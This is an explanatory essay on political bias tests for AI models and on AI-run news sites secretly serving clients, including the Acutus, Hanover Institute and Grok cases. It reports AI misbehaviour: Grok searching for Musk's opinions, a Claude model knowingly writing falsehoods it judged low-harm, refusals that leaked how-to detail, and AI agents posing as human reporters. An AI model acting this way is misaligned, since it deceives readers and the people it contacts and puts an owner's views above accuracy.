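Grok came within a point of the top in one test and last in the other. The tests used different versions of Grok under different conditions. Anthropic ran Grok with its developer's system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The scoring criteria also differ. A model that accepted every questioner's loaded premise could score well on Anthropic's test because it treated both sides alike, but it would break NewsBench's rule that a model should correct such premises.

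The ratios in the last column make the bias look worse than it is, because they count only the failed answers that had a clear direction. Opus 4.7, whose ratio was 12.7 to 1, failed the neutrality test in 17.8% of its answers. Experts who assigned directions agreed moderately well, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An OpenAI model did the final labelling, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the results because OpenAI's own chatbot had the most lopsided one.

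Anthropic has since used its test on newer models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026). The score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated the two sides more equally when users asked it for funny stories arguing a political position or asked it to convince them of one.

### Which way the errors fall

A model's fabrications may also lean politically. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022 and had each model answer one neutral question per article using only that article. A detection program then flagged sentences in the answers that the article did not support, and a classifier labelled them left or right.

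The share of unsupported sentences ranged from 7.8% for GPT-4o mini to 21.3% for a small DeepSeek model. Of the unsupported sentences, 67.5% leaned left. The collection had more left-leaning articles, which could explain some of that, but the share was still 63.2% when the article leaned right. At GPT-4o mini's rates, if they carried over to news writing, a 20-sentence story would contain about 1.6 unsupported sentences, with roughly 1 leaning left and 0.5 leaning right. An outlet would want to fix that, but the effect is small compared with that of an order to investigate only one party.

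The classifier is the weak point. It was trained on whole articles, had no neutral category and scored only 0.74 out of 1 on test articles. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that random mistakes would pull the result towards 50%, making their estimate cautious. But a classifier that tended to label bland sentences "left" would produce a leftward drift where none existed, and they concede that they cannot rule out unequal accuracy for the two sides. Running the classifier on the supported sentences from the same articles would help show whether this happened. All four models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

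The models were much less certain of their next words when they produced unsupported sentences. In the DeepSeek and Llama models, greater uncertainty made left-leaning errors more likely, which fits the idea that a model relies on patterns from training when it lacks information. The Mistral model's errors leaned left regardless of its certainty. An outlet could use uncertainty to decide which sentences a person should check, though OpenAI reveals too little of GPT-4o mini's output for outsiders to measure its uncertainty properly.

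### Objections to the tests

Developers have an interest in the results of their own tests. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade Claude and its competitors, and it reported that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Two models may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where GPT-5 passed a pair of responses as even-handed although one only sounded helpful and didn't do what the user had asked. Such cases matter for Llama 4, whose score differed most between the two graders.

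Wilde and colleagues object that many earlier tests used the Political Compass, a multiple-choice quiz that nobody has validated for judging news answers. They also consider it circular to derive a test's criteria from models' own outputs, and cite OpenAI's evaluation as an example. Their alternative is also limited, because it assigns a direction of lean only for American politics.

The larger problem for an automated publication is that all these tests measure answers to questions somebody else chose, while the publication's agents choose their own. The tests also compare Democrats with Republicans, and Birch and Alder have no party. A model could score 98% for even-handedness and still investigate one ferry company more readily than another, for example because its training text contained more complaints about that company.

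Even-handedness also offers no protection against the operator. A model gets a high score on Anthropic's test by arguing equally well for whichever side the request names. Such a model would help either Alder or Birch against the other just as readily. Anthropic also counts it as progress that Mythos 5.1 refused only 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5.

### What operators may ask for

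Anthropic tells the model to be balanced in the published system prompt for Claude.ai, its own chat site. Operators who build their own products on Claude do not have to use that prompt. Anthropic states in a footnote to its 2025 post that customers who connect their software directly to the model can configure it to reflect their own values and perspectives, as long as they follow the company's Usage Policy. *Birch Watch* could therefore tell Claude to write from the injured passengers' point of view.

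OpenAI likewise wants organisations to be able to customise ChatGPT, and describes its settings for tone and instructions as controls that "don't change the facts". That limit is reasonable for a chatbot, but an outlet can mislead its readers about Birch without changing any facts.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the Usage Policy bars anyone from using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate or spread misleading information about voting. The policy doesn't prohibit partisanship, and the company treats requests for ordinary campaign material as legitimate. This is in tension with one of the traits it has used in character training since 2024, under which Claude would not produce rhetoric for "political ads or propaganda". Anthropic calls these traits experimental and revises them regularly,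 so an operator can't be sure how a given version of Claude will handle requests that the policy allows but the trait rules out.

There are good reasons to let a model do one-sided work. Defence lawyers, campaign staff and consumer groups all do it, and a model that refused to look for damaging facts would be useless to a reporter investigating fraud. But a hidden commission can consist almost entirely of permitted steps. If the *Inquirer*'s operator asks for every safety complaint about Birch in the public record, and then for five accurate articles on the worst, each request looks like journalism. The deception lies in Alder's secret payment, which the agents' instructions never mention. The instructions themselves become deceptive only if the operator asks for a lie, for instance by telling an agent to email Birch's former employees under an invented reporter's name.

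### What models refuse

Tests of whether a model will obey harmful requests mostly use flagrant ones. Anthropic uses 300 harmful election prompts, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

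By September, Anthropic had found much the same with Mythos 5.1, which declined 99.67% of the harmful prompts and none of the legitimate ones. When a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well in a real call. When another user repeatedly rephrased a request for a list of invented supporters, the model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could make one.

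A model's refusals come from training, not from a lack of ability. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, which leaves out much of the training to refuse harmful requests. It told this version of Mythos 5.1 to run multi-week campaigns on a simulated social network, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude simulated the targets, so the scores do not show that the campaigns would work on people. The fully trained version refused both jobs, but an operator could avoid such refusals by removing them from a model with public weights.

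Models are less strict about falsehood when they expect little harm. Anthropic ran a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to follow system prompts that called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". It might judge a false accusation against a ferry company to be more harmful. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model to resist its operator for the sake of accuracy alone.

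None of the published descriptions of these tests mentions an order to collect true, damaging facts about one side. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, in which most models slanted summaries on request and agents found more support for a hypothesis when the prompt encouraged them to. The earlier argument about missing staff assumed that software refuses or exposes improper work too rarely to replace reporters as a check on the operator. That assumption looks sound when the operator directs a search in ordinary language, but it is weaker when the operator needs fake identities or invented evidence and uses a well-trained commercial model.

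A developer can also act after a publisher has misused its model. Anthropic runs automated classifiers that look for violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Its April update names no customer that it has cut off, so readers can't use it to estimate how often deceptive publishers get caught. Anthropic might notice hundreds of searches for complaints about one company, but the *Inquirer* and *Birch Watch* would both produce that pattern. Alder's payments would not pass through Anthropic's systems.

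### Grok's instructions and Grok's habits

The chatbot Grok provides the best-known public examples of both following an order and showing a habit that nobody appears to have ordered. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and also operates it on Musk's social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims were unrelated to users' questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not identify the person. Grok told users that its prompt required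 it to accept the story as real, but chatbots can invent such explanations.

The sudden start and quick repair suggest that an instruction caused the behavior, since retraining a model takes far longer than a few hours. Users noticed because the instruction also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, they could easily have blamed a leaning from training or bad sources.

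Engadget reports that Grok briefly censored sources that February if they accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too. This was closer to what a biased newsroom might do, and it is harder for readers to notice because leaving out a source doesn't put a strange sentence in the text.

After the May episode, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the public can comment on each change (The Decoder, 2025). This gives outsiders a dated record to compare with the chatbot's behaviour. An automated publication could easily post its prompts too. But readers must still trust that the posted prompt is the one in use, and the record covers only instructions.

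That limit mattered in July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4. Users noticed that when they asked for the model's opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The system prompt he got Grok to reveal contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated his views as relevant. xAI similarly explained that the model was looking for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them.

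On that account, the model picked up the habit in training and found Musk's opinions through its search tool, without anyone ordering it to. Outsiders can't rule out that xAI rewarded deference to Musk during training, because the company controls both the training and the prompt. A publisher renting a model from another company would be less likely to get such deference. Nobody has shown that newsroom agents look up their own proprietor's views, but an agent with the owner's name and access to web search could do so.

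xAI responded in July by editing the system prompt again. In May the company had fixed Grok by removing an instruction, and this time it added some to counter a habit from training. An outsider who finds that a slant disappeared after a prompt change therefore also has to see what the change was, because an operator can use a new instruction to suppress a leaning that no earlier instruction caused.

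## Known cases of commissioned automated publishing

Grok's misbehavior could be traced to a known company, but people who run an automated publication for a hidden client have good reason to stay anonymous. The best-documented suspected case is The Wire by Acutus, an American news site that launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, nuclear energy, pharmacy reform and cryptocurrency. The site had no masthead, bylines or named editors, and it called its work "independent reporting".

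### An interview request from "Michael Chen"

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a Michael Chen, who said he was writing for Acutus about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen supplied the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI safety group.

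Johnston writes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he could find nobody called Michael Chen publicly connected with Acutus. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed the email as entirely AI-generated. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, reports in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had also written to it in February, asking for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". That phrase presupposes that radicalism is escalating, just as an instruction to look into "Birch's safety failings" presupposes that there were failings.

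Johnston has a stake in the story. The Midas Project criticises OpenAI, and he believes that the political network he links to Acutus had earlier set up an anonymous Twitter account to attack him. One reader of Model Republic, the Midas Project publication that ran his investigation on 24 April, complained in a comment that its About page listed no author and that Johnston should say who funds him. But much of his evidence was in files that any visitor to Acutus could open, so a sceptic could have checked it.

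### What the site's code contained

Johnston ran all 94 articles through the AI detector Pangram, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human. Detector error is unlikely to explain this result, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing would flag about one in 94 human-written articles, and Pangram flagged 91. RuntimeWire and Redazione Zero openly publish AI-written articles, however, so the result is not evidence for or against a hidden client.

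The site's operators had left parts of their private editing screen in a JavaScript file that every visitor's browser downloaded. The screen included a form for creating a story. One box, labelled "AI Background Context", was for information the AI should use when generating questions and writing the article. Another was for questions that "the AI interviewer" might ask. One button generated a draft and another regenerated it, so an operator could keep trying until he got a draft he liked.

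Someone could enter a client's talking points in the first box and loaded questions in the second, but an honest editor could use the same boxes for a neutral briefing. Johnston calls his account of how the site worked a "best guess" based on the code, and he quotes nothing that anyone typed into the form. Without that text, nobody can tell whether the operators ordered attacks on particular people or only suggested topics.

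The site also exposed its story database, including a record of each article's automated review. The AI scored each article out of 100 for Associated Press style, quotation accuracy, source verification and something labelled only "acutus", and gave it a separate fact-checking status. For every category except "acutus", it listed problems and proposed corrections, and the system logged when somebody, presumably a human user, resolved each one. The "acutus" score might have measured house style or how well a draft served a client.

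A median of 44 seconds passed between the first resolved problem in an article and the last, and somebody published the article a median of 10 seconds after that. Johnston concludes that people put little effort into reviewing the articles. He is probably right, but the measurement begins with the first correction, so it would not count half an hour spent reading the draft beforehand.

Of the 94 articles, 42 had an overall reviewer status of "needs_revision", and the operators published all 42. The system may not have updated that status after someone corrected the articles. If the status was current, the operators overruled their reviewer on 45% of the articles. Unlike Forkast's automated scorer, the reviewer at Acutus evidently could not block publication.

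Johnston believes that Michael Chen is software. The code includes the term "reporter agent", and according to placeholder text on the editing screen, interviews submitted by the agent will appear there for review. If Chen is software, that would explain why Chen offered only written questions. Johnston's inference is reasonable, but the code doesn't show whether a person read or approved the email to Calvin before it was sent.

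Many quotations in the articles appear to come from existing web pages, but at least one person agreed to answer questions. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he took to be the work of "a number of independent journalists". The article quoting him was about hiring people for their skills, and it appeared eight days before a bill on the subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

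Other articles quoted unnamed Republican Senate staff and strategists, whose remarks suited whichever interest the article favoured. Johnston suspects that somebody fed these quotations directly into the system. An automated check would do little to catch this, because it can compare a quotation with the notes but cannot establish whether the notes are genuine.

### Who ran Acutus and who paid for it

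Johnston's account of who owns Acutus rests on a series of inferences that get progressively weaker. It starts with Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four Twitter posts that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or reposted two of them. This suggests a connection, since hardly anyone had heard of the site, but two posts are weak evidence. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and the site paid unusual attention to New Hampshire and Maine. It also ran a piece critical of Scott Brown, a Senate candidate whose opponent Hynes supported.

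Hynes also had experience running a news outlet, NH Journal, which he and other Republican operatives founded in 2010. The Hill later reported local scepticism about the outlet's independence.

The articles also overlapped with the interests of Novus's clients. In January, Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had lobbied for the reform and is on Novus's client list. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal source log included "PhRMA statements". The log is good evidence that the article drew on PhRMA's material, but weaker evidence that PhRMA paid for it, since any reporter covering the bill might have read the same statements.

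In another article, Hynes, speaking for Novus, praised the New Hampshire governor's housing policy. His remarks matched the position of the state's home builders' association, another Novus client, and the article disclosed no connection between Novus and Acutus. If Novus ran Acutus, this was a serious breach of the disclosure test. But many news sites quote PR people, so the quotation is only weak evidence that Novus ran the site.

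Johnston estimates that more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy for a particular interest, such as drug makers, cryptocurrency companies, data centres or Republican Senate campaigns. He remarks that no editorial identity connects these subjects but that a PR firm's client list might. However, if a firm has clients in many industries, its list will overlap somewhat with the subjects of almost any site about business and politics, and Johnston did not compare Novus's list with those of similar firms.

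The last connection is to the AI industry. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of the Acutus articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They criticised states that regulate it, cast doubt on Anthropic and blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI, much as people linked to the committee have done.

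Johnston concludes that the committee "may be using Acutus", which is more cautious than his headline's claim that it "appears to be funding" the site. A client list shows that two firms do business, but not what one pays the other to do. Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and noted that the company had not replied by press time. That article and Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* both relied on Johnston's reading of the code, so neither independently confirms it.

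Two advocacy groups that cited Johnston's investigation were less careful. Tech Oversight stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead to OpenAI itself, but Johnston's evidence only concerned a committee that OpenAI's president helped to fund.

### The answer from Leading the Future

Leading the Future's reply is the most important later development. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the committee as saying that it had not known of the platform until the article appeared and did not use it. The committee said an outside vendor had apparently "used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

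The committee had little reason to volunteer that one of its paid contractors had used Acutus, so the admission is fairly credible. It strengthens Johnston's case that the site was connected with the committee's work, but contradicts any suggestion that the committee ordered the articles. Both accounts could be largely true, because a contractor might spend a client's money on a tactic the client never asked about. The committee did not name the vendor in its statement or explain what "used" meant. The vendor might have run the site, bought articles on it or suggested subjects. Neither Hynes nor Novus appears to have answered Johnston's account publicly.

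Build American AI, the committee's nonprofit arm, gave a similar explanation in June, blaming an outside vendor after Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz traced several anonymous X accounts to it. According to Obsolete, one account mocked people who fear AI, while another posed as such a person and posted violent rhetoric. Using vendors makes denials hard to check. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that overlapping committees, think tanks and PR firms let funders claim ignorance, but accepts that the committee and OpenAI may be telling the truth.

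OpenAI's connection to the committee is disputed. The company says that Brockman and his wife donated in a personal capacity and that it neither directs the committee nor can see into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports a text message from May in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. A spokesman for the committee replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center and is open about its concern over AI risks, but the text message came from the man running the project, so it is hard to dismiss as a critic's guess. But the message concerns Build American AI's budget and is not evidence that OpenAI knew about Acutus.

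Brockman later withdrew from the committee. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, cites a New York Times report that he would not give the remaining $25 million of the $50 million the couple had promised. The report attributed the decision to intense backlash. By then the committee had drawn criticism for its attacks on candidates, its anonymous accounts and its payments to influencers, as well as for Acutus.

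Hosting and payment records could identify the operator, and the text in the form's boxes could show whether someone chose the articles' targets. Those facts would settle much of the argument. Nobody has publicly identified the AI model either. Johnston speculates that it was OpenAI's, in which case this use would probably breach the company's ban on political campaigning and lobbying. If it was, OpenAI could search its records for the account, but outsiders cannot.

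### A site with almost no readers

Acutus seems to have persuaded very few people. Plagiarism Today called it a clumsy experiment and "a dismal failure", with almost no traffic or engagement on social media, and reported in August that it had published nothing since Johnston's investigation. One of Johnston's readers called the site "largely inconsequential" and thought the people it had tricked into giving interviews were probably the worst affected. Plagiarism Today thought AI-made images and videos on social media had been better at swaying opinion, and it saw a much bigger threat in established media companies that use AI to produce dubious content.

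Acutus probably had little influence on public opinion, but an outlet can harm a target without having readers. Acutus ran an article about John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, after he suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The article listed the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and stated that Acutus had asked each one whether it knew about his remarks and intended to keep working with him. One client reportedly "privately indicated" that it no longer intended to.

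Acutus is the only source for that reply, and the reply does not establish that Sherman lost any work because of the site's message. Still, such a message puts pressure on a client as soon as it arrives, even if the article never appears. An ordinary reporter might also contact a subject's clients, but would have to spend time on it and ask under a real name.

Acutus may also have sought an audience beyond its direct visitors. It licensed its articles for anyone to republish and offered them to other publishers as a wire service. The site allowed AI companies' web crawlers and had an llms.txt file, which gives language models a simplified guide to a website. There is no public evidence that a chatbot repeated its claims, but another operation in 2026 made chatbots its main audience.

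### A think tank written for chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy publishes articles about Israel, antisemitism and the Palestinians. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that Israel pays for the institute and that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs it. Politico had identified the institute earlier in August. By 25 August, it had published more than 100 articles in less than a month, typically around a dozen every few days.

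Each headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The articles have no bylines, often include graphs, and cite real sources without linking to them. Gault's outlet, 404 Media, tested three of them with Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

Like Acutus, the institute has an llms.txt file. Piro also sells a service it calls "AI Story Optimization", which maps the pages that models read, finds where a client's story is thin or missing, and adds material there. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg warned potential customers that if models don't understand their story, "they'll tell someone else's". Together with the headlines, this is strong evidence that the institute wants chatbots to absorb its articles, though it doesn't show that they do.

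The method relies on the way chatbots search for pages that answer a user's question. A page with the same question as its headline may rank well, and if the chatbot repeats the page's argument, few people need to visit the site. An automated publication's agents could be influenced in the same way. While researching the war in Gaza, they might find the institute's articles and treat them as independent analysis, even if the publication's operator has no interest in the subject.

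One article on whether Israel has a policy of starvation in Gaza argues that six documents from five bodies are "a count of assertions" rather than a legal finding, because each body gathered material and applied its own threshold. Gault thinks the institute's answers often read like "word salad nonsense", but the awkward prose does contain an argument. Although several reports may rest on the same evidence, the article goes too far when it treats agreement between separate organisations as though it added nothing, which is bias by framing.

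Unlike Acutus, the institute identifies who is responsible for it. According to its About page, a notice at the foot of every page names the firm that distributes the material, and each report is filed on a public register at the US Justice Department, where agents of foreign clients must register. The institute withholds the researchers' names because, it says, a finding "should stand or fall on its sources" and the subject attracts harassment.

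A visitor who scrolls down can find out whose work the website is, so it is not a hidden commission by the definition used here. But the website is meant to reach people who ask chatbots about Gaza, and they may get the institute's argument without the notice that discloses the funder's role.

### Records requests against university diversity staff

People can run a directed search without AI. In February 2025, administrators at four large public universities in the American Midwest received records requests on the same day from sites that looked like local news outlets. The sites belonged to Metric Media, a partisan network that takes payment from political groups. They requested every email employees had sent in the previous year containing the words "BIPOC, Indigenous, Latinx, Diversity, and Non-white". Columbia Journalism Review's *How a Network of Pink-Slime News Sites...* traces these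 requests to a wider campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan sites that imitate local newspapers.

Other groups used different methods. Accuracy in Media, a conservative nonprofit, posted hidden-camera videos of administrators discussing their diversity work, hoping to catch them contradicting rules that restricted it. The Oversight Project, an offshoot of the conservative Heritage Foundation, asked North Carolina's public universities for every syllabus containing terms such as "gender identity" or "restorative justice". The Tow Center's investigation found that some of the money came from conservative philanthropists and from foundations that had received funding from the Koch family. Faculty and staff lost their jobs because of the campaign.

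The search words determined the target before anyone read an email. They were also so broad that they would match a biologist's email about the diversity of beetles. As with Cedar's 200 records, a collection this large would almost certainly contain something that looked embarrassing. The investigation mentions no matching request to the same universities for emails about other subjects, such as donors or athletics.

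The requests can be defended, because public universities spend public money, some were subject to rules against this kind of teaching, and a watchdog may reasonably check whether they comply. But the sites presented themselves as local news rather than as campaigners against diversity programmes, so this was not a declared mission.

Mass requests of this kind involve writing each request, chasing replies and reading thousands of emails. An AI agent could do most of this work for very little money. The Midwestern campaign needed people at each stage, and some of them might eventually talk about it.

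The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026) describes the California Courier, another site that imitates a local paper. It uses an established newspaper's name, advertises on Facebook and does not disclose its apparent Republican ties. The name gives readers a reason to trust the site, whether a person or a machine writes its articles.

### Invented reporters and bought names

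The South Florida Standard went further and invented its whole staff. Its editor-in-chief was supposedly Sofia Delgado, a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*, found that Delgado and her colleagues were AI creations with fake portraits and made-up biographies. Most had no professional history beyond the site, apart from a few unused social media profiles created in early 2026. The site used AI to rewrite articles from real news outlets. Its administrators told Payne they had not meant to plagiarise.

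Payne had trouble identifying those administrators and concluded that the people behind such sites can easily stay hidden. Without knowing the owner, a reader cannot tell what the site was for. Its subjects included a stalemate over Florida's budget, federal health workers who resigned over assignments at Guantanamo Bay, and deaths in state mental hospitals, which do not point to an obvious target. Because the articles came from other outlets, any slant would lie in which ones the operators chose to copy. To detect it, a person would have to compare the site with everything it could have copied.

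Someone might also create a site like this to earn money from advertising, or to build an audience before using it for something else. Any of these operators would have reason to invent a friendly local editor, so fake reporters are evidence of deception but not evidence that anyone commissioned the site.

Brown Brothers Media is a case of automated publishing driven by profit alone. Three brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, own the company, which buys established online publications about subjects such as space travel, parenting and business. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that it then fills them with AI-generated articles to attract readers from Google and other platforms. They count many thousands of these articles a month, and also accuse the company of plagiarism and of using fake writers. Former insiders told them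 that it had dismissed a large share of its writers as it adopted AI. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily verify.

The company wants traffic, so it will run a story about a space launch or a difficult mother-in-law if people click on it. An operator like this has no reason to pursue Birch for months after readers lose interest, whereas a client such as Alder would keep paying. The company's huge audience, if its figures are right, also suggests that AI text alone does not make a site fail as Acutus did. Brown Brothers bought names that readers and search engines already trusted.

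According to Plagiarism Today, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam news sites by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. If most of them exist to earn advertising money, a newly discovered AI-written site with invented staff is more likely to be run for ad revenue than for a secret client.

### Cases that AI companies found

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users and linked them to the Burke Institute, a website that presents itself as a think tank. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the site carried dozens of misattributed articles and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. One listed author learned that the site was using her name only when Fortune contacted her, and others had died before the institute was founded. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank.

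Anyone can check the false author listings, which support OpenAI's account, but the link to Russian users relies on the company's private records. The institute seems to have promoted a country's reputation instead of pursuing a chosen person or company, so it resembles the Hanover Institute more than Acutus.

OpenAI took similar action in October against operations in Russia and Iran that had used its chatbot to spread geopolitical messages, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran*. These bans show that a developer can sometimes use its own records to catch a deceptive publisher. But the developer also decides which cases to make public, and OpenAI would face an awkward choice if its records ever implicated a group that its president had funded.

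### How each case came to light

| Case | Evidence that exposed it | What is known about who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus | A suspicious email, then code and review records left open on the site | A vendor of Leading the Future apparently used it; the operator is unconfirmed |
| Hanover Institute | Its own legal notice, its file for language models and Piro's marketing | Israel pays and Piro runs it |
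| Campus records requests | Near-identical requests on the same day, and the groups' funding | Metric Media, allied nonprofits and their donors |
| South Florida Standard | Staff with no past, and articles that matched other outlets' work | Unnamed administrators |
| Brown Brothers Media | Former insiders, article counts and the company's own boasts | The three brothers who own it |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI's account records and authors who had not agreed to appear | Banned Russian accounts, according to OpenAI; the institute disputes this |

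Slanted writing does not seem to have given away any of these operators. Johnston started with an email and then found an editing screen that a competent programmer would have kept out of the public code. If the operators had removed it, locked the database and given Chen a plausible career history, Johnston would have had only a few AI-written articles, two posts by a PR man and a client list. Careless operators are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, and these cases are a poor guide to how many careful operators exist.

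## Signs that a search was aimed at a chosen target

A more careful operator than the one behind Acutus would keep the editing screen off the public site. But readers would still see the articles, targets would see the emails, and reporters could compare the dates the operator chose with public records.

At least ten features of this visible work can point to a directed search, though honest outlets sometimes show every one of them. A feature is evidence of a directed search only to the extent that it is more likely in a directed search than in ordinary reporting. If four in five articles from directed searches quote an angry former employee, and so do four in five from honest investigations, such a quotation does not help a reader tell which kind of work produced the article.

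### What readers can see

Heavy coverage of one target is the easiest sign to spot, but an honest outlet might also publish eight of its ten ferry articles on Birch, because it has a good source there or because Birch is the worst line. Concentration is more suspicious when the subject has little to do with the outlet's supposed beat. Kennedy (2025), in *Dubious UK local news websites, Russian links and cash for coverage*, found London-based sites that looked like local news but covered obscure Russian business figures at length. Another sign is that several targets share one enemy. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Wall Street stock promoter who set up a seemingly legitimate news site after journalists had scrutinised him, and used it to attack his critics in the media.

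Concentrated coverage of one target is stronger evidence if the outlet ignores similar conduct by the target's rivals. An outlet that runs a long article about a late lifeboat inspection at Birch ought to be interested in an equally late one at Alder. It may not know about the one at Alder, particularly if Alder's records are harder to get. A reader can check by sending the outlet the public record on Alder. One ignored tip is weak evidence, because newsrooms ignore a lot of tips. Ignoring several well-documented tips about Alder while printing anonymous complaints about Birch is harder to excuse.

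Weak findings published at length suggest that somebody needed an article regardless of what the search found. A human reporter who has spent a month investigating Birch may feel that need without outside pressure. At an automated publication, length is even weaker evidence, because an agent can write 900 words about a late form as easily as about a sinking. It is more useful to compare the article with the same outlet's treatment of equally minor findings about other companies.

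The lack of any story clearing the target is also weak evidence of a directed search. If 95% of directed searches and 85% of ordinary investigations never produce such a story, its absence is only about 1.1 times as likely under a directed search as under an ordinary investigation. Coverage of a public event is a better test. An outlet that ran three articles on a regulator's inquiry into Birch should also report that the regulator closed it without action.

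Unnamed sources who always agree with the article, like those Johnston noticed at Acutus, are another warning sign. Honest articles can have such sources too, because employees may stay anonymous for fear of losing their jobs and editors tend to choose quotations that support the story. But real sources usually know specific details, some of which complicate the story. A date or document that others can check is more useful than a source's opinion.

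### What targets can see

A request for comment may arrive with the headline already written, as Nathan Calvin's did. This doesn't prove the search was aimed at a chosen target, because reporters often contact the subject after drafting a story, and in fairness they should detail their accusations. Software that generates a title along with its questions would also include a headline for a flattering story. The target can learn more by replying with a checkable fact that contradicts the headline. An honest outlet should change the headline or explain why the fact doesn't matter. Ignoring the reply suggests the conclusion was fixed, though it could also be carelessness.

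Contacting a target's clients or employer is more unusual. Acutus contacted the clients of the AI safety advocate John Sherman and named a former lieutenant governor who advised his nonprofit. It reported that she had not answered its requests and "did not denounce the calls for violence", which treats her silence as a position. Clients can be legitimate witnesses, though, and newspapers ask sponsors whether they will stand by an athlete after a scandal. Much depends on what the publication asks. Asking a hotel whether Birch's boats delivered its guests safely may produce facts about Birch, while asking whether the hotel will keep using Birch mainly puts pressure on the hotel.

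### Dates, clients and owners

Reporters can compare an outlet's publication dates with the dates of a funder's bills, lawsuits and sales. Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers ten days before the president signed a law against them, but journalists also write about bills when they are about to pass. Some matches will be coincidences. If a funder has six important dates a year and an investigator counts any article published in the ten days before one of them, those periods cover about 60 days, so about 16% of articles would match even if the outlet published at random. A match with a date only the funder knew, such as the start of confidential talks to buy Birch, would be much stronger evidence than a match with a scheduled vote.

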